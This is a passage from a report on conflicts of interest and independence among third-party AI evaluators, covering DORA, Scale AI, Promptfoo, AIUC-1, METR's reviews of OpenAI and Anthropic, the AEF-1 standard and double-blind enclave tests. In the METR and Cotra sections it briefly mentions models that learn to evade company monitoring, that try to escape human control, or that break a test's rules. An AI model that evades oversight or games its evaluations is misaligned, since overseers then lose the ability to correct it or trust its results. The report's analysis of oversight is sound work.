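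Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting, a non-profit that tracks voting equipment, told Votebeat that people should judge the company by its performance in certification, testing and audits, not by its owner's politics. That is good advice where officials can count paper ballots, because the count does not depend on who owns the scanner. Ownership matters more for an AI evaluator, because few of the people who rely on its results can check them.

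### Supervising a supplier that banks cannot easily drop

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals directly with suppliers that are hard to replace. Since January 2025 it has set rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the regulators' first annual report on such failures, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*.

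EU law lets three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate a supplier as critical. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets four criteria: the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the institutions that rely on the supplier, their use of it for critical functions, and the difficulty of replacing it. To judge how hard a supplier is to replace, the authorities consider how many real alternatives exist, whether the technology is proprietary, and what it would cost to move the data.

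In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 critical ICT third-party providers, their first such list, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Before deciding, they collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, assessed the suppliers, and let those they considered critical respond. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialists in financial technology, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

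One of the three authorities serves as lead overseer for each designated supplier and can demand documents, summon representatives, enter premises and seal records. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is about half a percent of a year's turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months.

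The penalty does not apply to suppliers that refuse to follow the overseer's recommendations. A supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why not, and the overseer can publicly name a supplier whose explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. They must give those firms time to move, so removing a large cloud company could be as slow as the browsers' staged removal of Symantec.

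The overseer also has less power outside the EU, where it can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the foreign government does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers.

Designated suppliers pay the full cost of their own supervision but do not choose the overseer, so none can threaten to switch to a more lenient one. This removes the main danger of having the audited company pay. However, the overseer may consider certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides. If it relies heavily on them, verifiers chosen by the supplier regain much of their influence.

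DORA mainly aims to keep services running, so an overseer would have little reason to act on a compliance vendor whose software never fails but which passes too many of its customers. Specialist AI developers are not yet on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in December 2026 expected them to meet the criteria in future, and that some AI companies had expressed interest in joining. A small AI evaluator would probably not qualify, even if it were the only firm able to run an important test.

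### Scale AI and Meta

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. The two would develop tests together. Scale AI said that developers could test a model once and share the results with safety institutes in several countries. Developers could also choose not to share the results, which would let them shop for a favourable opinion.

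Four months later Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack* cites a Reuters report of 13 June 2025 that puts the investment at $14 billion. The deal gave Scale a reason to evaluate Meta's models leniently, and gave Meta's competitors a reason to hesitate before giving Scale their unreleased models. Both problems can arise without misconduct, and the stake is not evidence that any result was biased.

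Governments kept working with Scale AI, which announced a memorandum of understanding with Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 (Scale AI, 2025). If a government builds its testing programme around one firm's methods and that firm takes on a new shareholder, the government has to accept the change or start again with another firm.

### OpenAI and Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software helps businesses find weaknesses in AI systems during development. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that once the purchase was final, it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents.

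A business that uses Promptfoo to test an agent built on an OpenAI model would then depend on OpenAI for both the model and the test. The software might improve, because OpenAI knows its models better than outsiders do. But OpenAI would decide which new attacks to add and how soon, and a customer comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's would have less reason to trust the result.

Promptfoo's users have some protection because part of the software is open source. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that OpenAI promised to keep improving that part. If OpenAI stopped, others could copy the code and maintain it themselves. They would still need the skill to write new tests, since developers soon learn to block the attacks on an old list.

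### Who does what in AIUC-1

A verifier can have conflicting roles without any takeover. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched in 2025. Companies that sell agents can get a certificate to show their customers. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, describes this division of roles:

| Role | Holder |
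|---|---|
| Writes the standard | AIUC |
| Runs the technical tests | AIUC |
| Collects other evidence and writes the audit report | An auditor chosen by the applicant |
| Accredits the auditors | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Sells the insurance that certification makes possible | AIUC |

The applicant pays, and Zeltser compares this to issuers paying for their credit ratings. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which product to submit, and a buyer may use a different one.

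Companies outside AIUC helped develop the AIUC-1 standard. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, says more than 60 security leaders were involved. Their involvement probably makes the standard more practical, but some contributors are also customers. The software company UiPath became a founding technical contributor in November 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *UiPath Becomes Founding Contributor to AIUC-1 Security Standard* (2025). BriefGlance's *UiPath Sets AI Security Bar with First-of-its-Kind Agent Certification* reports that UiPath then became the first company to earn the certificate, after more than 2,000 technical evaluations.

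AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business keeps them honest, because they lose money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. Weil makes the same argument for insurers as verifiers. For AIUC, the argument's strength depends on how many certified companies buy its insurance and how much of each loss it bears itself, since insurers often pass part of their risk to others. If a lenient certificate adds $200,000 to a company's expected claims, half of certified companies buy the insurance, and AIUC bears 20% of the claims, then the certificate costs AIUC an average of 0.5 × 0.2 × $200,000, or $20,000. AIUC would still profit if being lenient brought in more than $20,000 per certificate.

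In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2 reports, partnered with AIUC. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports answer to licensing boards, so the SOC 2 examination has some outside oversight. The partnership does not by itself separate AIUC's testing from its certificates or insurance sales.

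Applicants can increasingly choose among auditors. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it could also assess companies against AIUC-1. But AIUC runs the tests whichever auditor an applicant picks. Auditors therefore compete for applicants, which could encourage leniency, while customers have no alternative to AIUC's tests if those prove poor.

### Four sources of lock-in and their remedies

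Proprietary formats tie customers to a vendor when only its software can read the evidence. An open format, which anyone may use, solves this problem. The EAC's 2021 guidelines require voting systems to use common data formats, and several officials told the agency that this could help different systems work together. DORA requires contracts to guarantee that customers get their data back in an easily accessible format when the contract ends or the supplier fails. For an AI test, the file would need to hold the questions, the model's raw answers, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, because the next evaluator could do little with an overall score alone.

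Even if the old evaluator's results are readable, they may not be comparable with a new evaluator's. Suppose the old evaluator found dangerous answers in 12% of tests last year, and the new one finds them in 18% this year. Either the model got worse or the new test is stricter. If the two tests give 12% and 18% on the same model, the new test is stricter, and a later score of 15% on it would be an improvement.

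Escrow makes that comparison possible after an evaluator closes or is sold. An independent custodian holds the code, questions and records, and releases them on agreed conditions. The EAC similarly keeps an approved copy of each certified voting system's software, which officials can use to check that a machine runs the right version. But escrow does not provide the staff to maintain what is held. A custodian of AI tests would also have to keep the questions secret, because a developer that obtained them could train its model to pass.

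When expertise is scarce, a regulator needs a second supplier, and that supplier needs real work every year to keep its staff. Suppose a regulator buys ten assessments a year at $400,000 each. If it gives three of them to a smaller firm that charges 25% more, it spends an extra $300,000, or 7.5% of its budget, and has a replacement that already knows the work. The two suppliers also have to stay separate. DORA requires financial firms to consider whether they are giving several important contracts to closely connected suppliers.

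Rules can create lock-in by naming a particular product or standard. Some American states' laws refer to federal voting standards from 2005 or earlier. Hovland's report warns that these laws could effectively ban machines built to the 2021 guidelines, because the old and new requirements sometimes conflict. A law that required an AIUC-1 certificate would go further and make one company unavoidable. Legislators can instead describe what a test must establish and let a regulator approve equivalent tests.

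A supplier can also change owners while its name stays in the rule or contract. The remedy is to require advance notice of the change and let the regulator suspend approval until it has examined the buyer. DORA requires contracts for critical services to make the supplier report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service. A sale like Scale AI's might not count, since the service can continue unchanged while the evaluator acquires a stake in the result. Notice also achieves little if the regulator has no other supplier to use.

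### The case for fewer, larger verifiers

Splitting model testing among many firms is expensive. Suppose a good test for dangerous abilities costs $3 million to develop and $200,000 to run on each model. A single firm that assesses ten models spends $500,000 per model. Five firms that each develop their own test and assess two models spend $1.7 million per model. The single firm also gains more experience, so it is more likely to recognise an unusual result.

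Scale AI defended its appointment with a similar argument, that without outside evaluators each government would have to build its own costly testing operation. Some American states buy voting equipment centrally to standardise it, control prices and spare counties the work. Maryland law requires a single system statewide. The uneven sampling in the Independent Foreclosure Review showed that consistency also matters for the people affected.

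But if everyone relies on a single evaluator, any weakness in its test affects the evaluation of every model, and a regulator will hesitate to remove that evaluator. Most of the savings come from sharing the cost of developing a test, which is possible even if several firms run it. A government could own the test and license two or three firms to apply it. Any flaw in the test would still affect all of those firms' results, so the government would also need to pay at least one evaluator to design a different test.

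## What AI evaluators disclose about their independence

New York's bank regulator spent two years finding out how Promontory had reworded its reports for a client. AI evaluators, by contrast, now often state at the top of a report who could have cut material from it or stopped its publication. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives some of the fullest statements. Because evaluators write these statements about themselves, they are good evidence of the power a developer had over a report but weaker evidence of how the developer used it.

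### OpenAI's power to block a report

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before it was published. METR describes an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and not interfere with its conclusions about safety. It reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften its tone.

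OpenAI's legal rights went further than that understanding and would have allowed it to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

Terms like these can also distort the public record. If a developer commissions ten evaluations and blocks the three harshest, the other seven can each be published with a truthful statement that the developer changed nothing. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but readers could not tell without a public log of commissioned evaluations.

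METR tested the finished model and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. It did all this through an API, a software connection to a model running on the developer's machines. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*.

METR had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than a customer gets, but it was still fairly shallow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, which is what METR had, evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens them fully and lets evaluators retrain the model. METR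 notes that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether a model is learning to evade the company's monitoring, because that takes deep access to internal systems.

### What Anthropic could cut

In October 2026, METR staff reviewed one section of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers changed some details but no conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

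METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed about two weeks later, and its evaluators had much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

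| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What METR could examine | The model through an API, its reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | One internal report | Internal data, and interviews with about 15 employees |
| What the developer could do | Block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
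| What happened, according to METR | No changes to conclusions | No redactions, minor changes | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had a full veto, but removed a great deal when its rights were narrower. The most likely reason is that the October reviewers had read only one document, which Anthropic was also releasing in a public version, so they had little confidential information to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence, because an evaluator that learns nothing confidential will have nothing to redact.

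The November terms gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Readers still cannot check the redacted evidence. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert's reading would be most valuable for that kind of evidence, but outside experts cannot see it.

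The best sign of METR's independence is that it disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to write that, and Anthropic let it stand. This is only one case, though, and METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of catastrophic risk.

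### Free credits and a job offer

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did receive free tokens for Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. In another 2026 inquiry, into OpenAI's agents, METR used roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied.

Credits of this kind cost OpenAI less than their face value, because it provides the service itself. They are worth a lot more to an evaluator, which would otherwise have to raise the money elsewhere or do a smaller study. A non-profit that refuses all fees can still come to depend on the companies it examines for the resources to do its work.

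METR publicly disclosed that one of the evaluators on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The disclosure does not show whether the talks influenced the report, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the question.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and now chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. In December 2025 the Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its authors include staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on independence, access and transparency.

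The standard's main conditions include these:

- **Control.** The company whose system is under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. These include any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator.
- **Access.** The evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics it is evaluating. Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 does not say which kind of access is necessary for which purpose.

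Evaluators use a checklist to report whether they meet these conditions. One question asks whether anyone on the evaluation team also has a job with the company being evaluated or a direct competitor. The evaluator answers the question itself, and a false answer could embarrass it later only if somebody else discovered it.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum added conditions on payment and publication in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like that of its staff. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any reward that depends on their findings. It would let companies redact reports only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time. It also calls for evaluators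 to be able to speak directly to the company's board and to have funding that will continue after an unflattering report.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions in METR's November assessment, keeping useful secrets from other developers, probably counts as protecting intellectual property under the redaction rule. The rule limits the reasons for redacting but not the amount, so a company could follow it and still remove most of the important evidence.

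The letter cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. All three have staff among its authors, so their adoption does not show that other evaluators, or developers, accept the standard.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies the influence of AI companies on academic work, published two criticisms of the Forum in late 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents. Bak-Coleman made the accompanying charts with extensive help from AI and invites corrections, so any single link in them needs checking.

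People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The second post, published on 3 December, is a critique of its text.

Bak-Coleman objects that the employment question covers only people employed by the company at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer "No". The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

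The wording of the question supports this objection. However, AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which is broad enough to cover a job offer, and METR disclosed the job talks at Anthropic even though the checklist answer was "No". But evaluators do not always read the duty so broadly. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. A question about the past four years would remove the doubt and take almost no effort to answer.

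**Competitors' stakes.** AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't forbid that company's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman is right about the standard, but the Forum's later letter is stricter and excludes evaluators that any frontier AI company owns or governs.

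In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who works there, and then assesses the company. No question on the checklist covers this. The general duty to disclose might cover it if the evaluator thought the relationship was relevant, but evaluators with the most to hide are the least likely to think so.

An evaluator does not have to disclose that its donors own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor holds $500 million of a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A harsh report that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual grant. The ban on control by the developer does not cover this case, because the donor is separate from the developer.

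Some donors may fund this work because they worry about AI, and accept the loss. Bak-Coleman anticipates another objection, that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that the problem is structural, whatever the individuals intend. Under its own policy, METR similarly considers whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published all the details of a conflict, but nobody can apply that test to a donor whose holdings are secret.

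An evaluator that wants a developer to grant it access again has a reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 cannot deal with this conflict of interest, and no rewording would help. Every evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has the same conflict, so disclosing it would not help readers tell evaluators apart. Only an evaluator that has a right to return, or is sent by someone other than the developer, is free of it.

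Bak-Coleman shows that an evaluator could meet AEF-1 and still have serious conflicts of interest. None of the examples shows a biased result, just as the voting machine reviews did not show an altered election.

### Goodfire and a rival's money

OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments in November 2026. One of the assessors was Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round.

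A rival's stake in an evaluator creates different risks from a client's fee. Anthropic could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI, or from anything Goodfire learned about how OpenAI builds its models. Goodfire has the usual reason to be lenient if it hopes for more work from OpenAI. These two pressures may not cancel out, because they may affect different parts of the work.

Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements confirm the investment and the assessment, but not whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment because of it. OpenAI may also have judged the risk acceptable, since it has the most to lose from a leak. The public has less protection, because readers of Goodfire's findings need to know the size of the stake and whether it came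 with a board seat or a right to information.

Full takeovers, such as OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, at least make headlines. A small investment can disappear into a list of backers.

### Who can send an embedded evaluator home

Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a plant's owner cannot end their posting over a report it dislikes, while the AI companies choose their embedded evaluators and agree on the terms with them.

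Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff were getting employee-like access, and also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025. The Forum's letter would exclude evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, so Accenture would probably not qualify. Accenture may have separated its evaluators from the people who sell Anthropic's products, but its income would still depend partly on the relationship.

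Choosing several evaluators reduces the harm from any one evaluator's conflict of interest, provided the company lets them publish disagreements. The Forum's letter also calls for this.

Working arrangements can also limit evaluators' independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict them after a worrying finding. It lists security measures such as company-managed devices, escorts and activity logs, and warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the review. A company that manages the evaluators' laptops and reads the logs can see what they are investigating, and employees they interview may guess that it can.

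*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the arrangements evaluators work under, and examines whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. It applies this question to Kenya's part in an international exercise to test AI agents. Kenya had access through the exercise, but the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether it could be renewed. A government can therefore be listed as a tester without being able to repeat the test.

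Deep access also makes an evaluator a more attractive target for attackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. It had already commissioned a SOC 2 report on its evaluation platform in 2025, so it too relies on a verifier that it chose. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, since few of its readers would otherwise have learned of either incident.

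### Stricter rules in Frontier AI Auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes more than disclosure. It calls for standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A cooling-off rule could have prevented someone in job talks with Anthropic from joining the company soon after assessing it.

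The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with considerable reliance on the company's information | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Company-wide risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
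| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels are useful alongside AEF-1 because a conflict of interest and a lack of access are separate problems. An auditor with no ties to a company may know only what the company tells it, while a former employee may have a conflict of interest but know exactly where to look.

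Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports, but they want boards, executives and in some cases regulators to get the full text. A regulator with the full text of METR's November assessment could have judged whether Anthropic's redactions were fair without revealing the company's secrets to competitors.

A ban on auditors owning shares in their clients is simple to write, but a limit on revenue from any one client is harder because the market has so few customers. If an audit firm's only clients are five frontier developers, at least one of them must supply 20% or more of its revenue. A 15% limit would force the firm to have at least seven clients or find another source of income. New firms usually start with one or two clients, so they would break the limit immediately.

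Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. They discuss several but endorse none. Choosing one would be awkward because the group includes staff of donor-funded non-profits, the insurer AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, and almost any payment model would help some of their employers and hurt others. Evidence from other industries doesn't settle the choice, since the Gujarat trial changed how auditors were paid at the same time as it introduced random assignment and back-checks.

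The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to provide accreditation and funding. The paper notes that safety claims about AI systems still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. A clearinghouse would take the choice of assessor away from the companies, though it would need funding that the developers could not withdraw.

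### When the law requires an audit

New York City requires bias audits and disclosure from employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. The city's rules exclude auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker, but the employer or maker still chooses and pays the auditor.

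The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. The law sets no pass mark and relies on publication to embarrass employers with bad results.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures soon after the law took effect. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (4.6%) had published audits and 13 had posted the notices that employers must give to applicants. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its software does not influence decisions enough for the law to apply, and it does not have to publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

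Enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which waits for complaints before it investigates. The department had received two complaints about such tools in two years, and the city's helpline had misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

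The Comptroller's review in effect checked the regulator's work, and it suggests that few violations were known because no one had looked very hard. The Comptroller identified 17 possible violations but did not prove that all of them broke the law.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the New York law. They found that auditors had trouble getting data and that there was wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law left enough undefined that auditors, vendors and employers worked out its meaning among themselves. A duty to hire an independent auditor is weak when the parties can decide what the auditor examines and whether the duty applies.

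The findings apply only partly to frontier AI. A handful of frontier developers are much easier to watch than thousands of employers, and they clearly make AI models. But developers could also narrow the scope of an audit, and a regulator that waits for complaints would learn little about systems inside a company.

### Asking the auditors

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) was the first broad survey of people who audit AI systems. The researchers catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leading practitioners. Only about 1% of respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. The researchers recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and evaluation and possibly accreditation of auditors.

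Auditors stand to gain from mandatory audits, so their support for regulation is weak evidence that it would work. Their support for checks on auditors is more informative, because those checks would take up their time and some could lose their business. The survey also predates most testing of large language models. The New York interviews and the 2025 interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* are newer but much smaller, and neither set can show how common conflicts of interest are.

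### The evaluators' defence

Few people outside AI companies know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many of them used to work for one. A strict rule against former employees would exclude much of the available talent. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to two and a half full-time people, so removing one full-time member would have reduced it by 40%.

This is a good argument against excluding people, but it gives little reason to withhold their ties from readers. A team can disclose in one sentence that an evaluator left OpenAI last year, without losing anyone.

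Access also depends largely on the developer's consent. An evaluator that insists on an unlimited right to publish may get no access, and then the public learns nothing. METR makes this case for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, which it considers a valuable way to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. The terms of access have improved. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year later, METR's team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and had the right to disclose that its report had been redacted.

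But each improvement is fragile because it depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic gave METR better terms after publicly committing to stronger outside assessment, and it could offer worse ones next year. Evaluators would have a stronger position if they all refused terms below a common minimum, and getting them to do so is probably the most useful thing AEF-1 could achieve. The minimum would fail if a developer could hire a firm that had not signed up.

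The evaluators can also fairly claim to disclose more than many older professions did. Neither voters nor Ciber's clients knew that Ciber's accreditation was in trouble, and the OCC would not tell a senator which foreclosure consultant had done poor work. METR, by contrast, voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI could block its conclusions. Critics like Bak-Coleman rely heavily on the evaluators' own disclosures, so a less open evaluator would have looked more independent. If readers penalize only disclosed conflicts, evaluators will learn to disclose fewer of them.

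### What a truthful disclosure leaves out

Even a complete list of an evaluator's interests would not show whether those interests affected its work. Given the same job offer, one evaluator might soften a report and another might make it harsher to show that the offer had no influence. A list also omits unwritten pressure and tests that an evaluator decided not to propose because the developer would have refused them.

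Independence does not guarantee a sound method. METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and its result depended on how it scored attempts that broke the rules of the test. Three ways of scoring them gave about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. A less scrupulous evaluator could have published only one without changing its answers on the AEF-1 checklist.

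Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra wants the evidence published so that outsiders can debate it and standards can develop. For the risks where the science is weakest, disclosing an evaluator's financial interests is a poor substitute for publishing the data, which are what developers most want to redact.

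## Technical prototypes for checking AI without trusting one vendor

Developers often redact reports and limit access to protect their secrets. Engineers are building tools that let outsiders check a claim about a model without seeing those secrets or relying on a single company. Most are prototypes, and all still require trust in somebody, often a chip maker.

### A test that keeps both sides' secrets

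An evaluator who sends test questions through a developer's API reveals them to the developer, which may later train on them, deliberately or by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would have to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has given an outsider a leading model's weights to keep a test secret.

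*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that avoids both risks, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. Both the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions went into a secure enclave, where the chip encrypts the memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, ran the test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

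Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running and compare it with the software they expected.
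4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a dummy model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real files and code, and may black out confidential parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

In step 6, each side may have to approve code that it cannot fully read. A program therefore checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as a function that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the blacked-out code cannot leak the questions.

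AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its run, then gave Google a confidential report, according to the research site MINT. Nobody published a safety score for Gemini, so the public learned that the method can work but not how Gemini performed. AVERI took no payment for the evaluation, although it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

### How much of the pilot rested on Google

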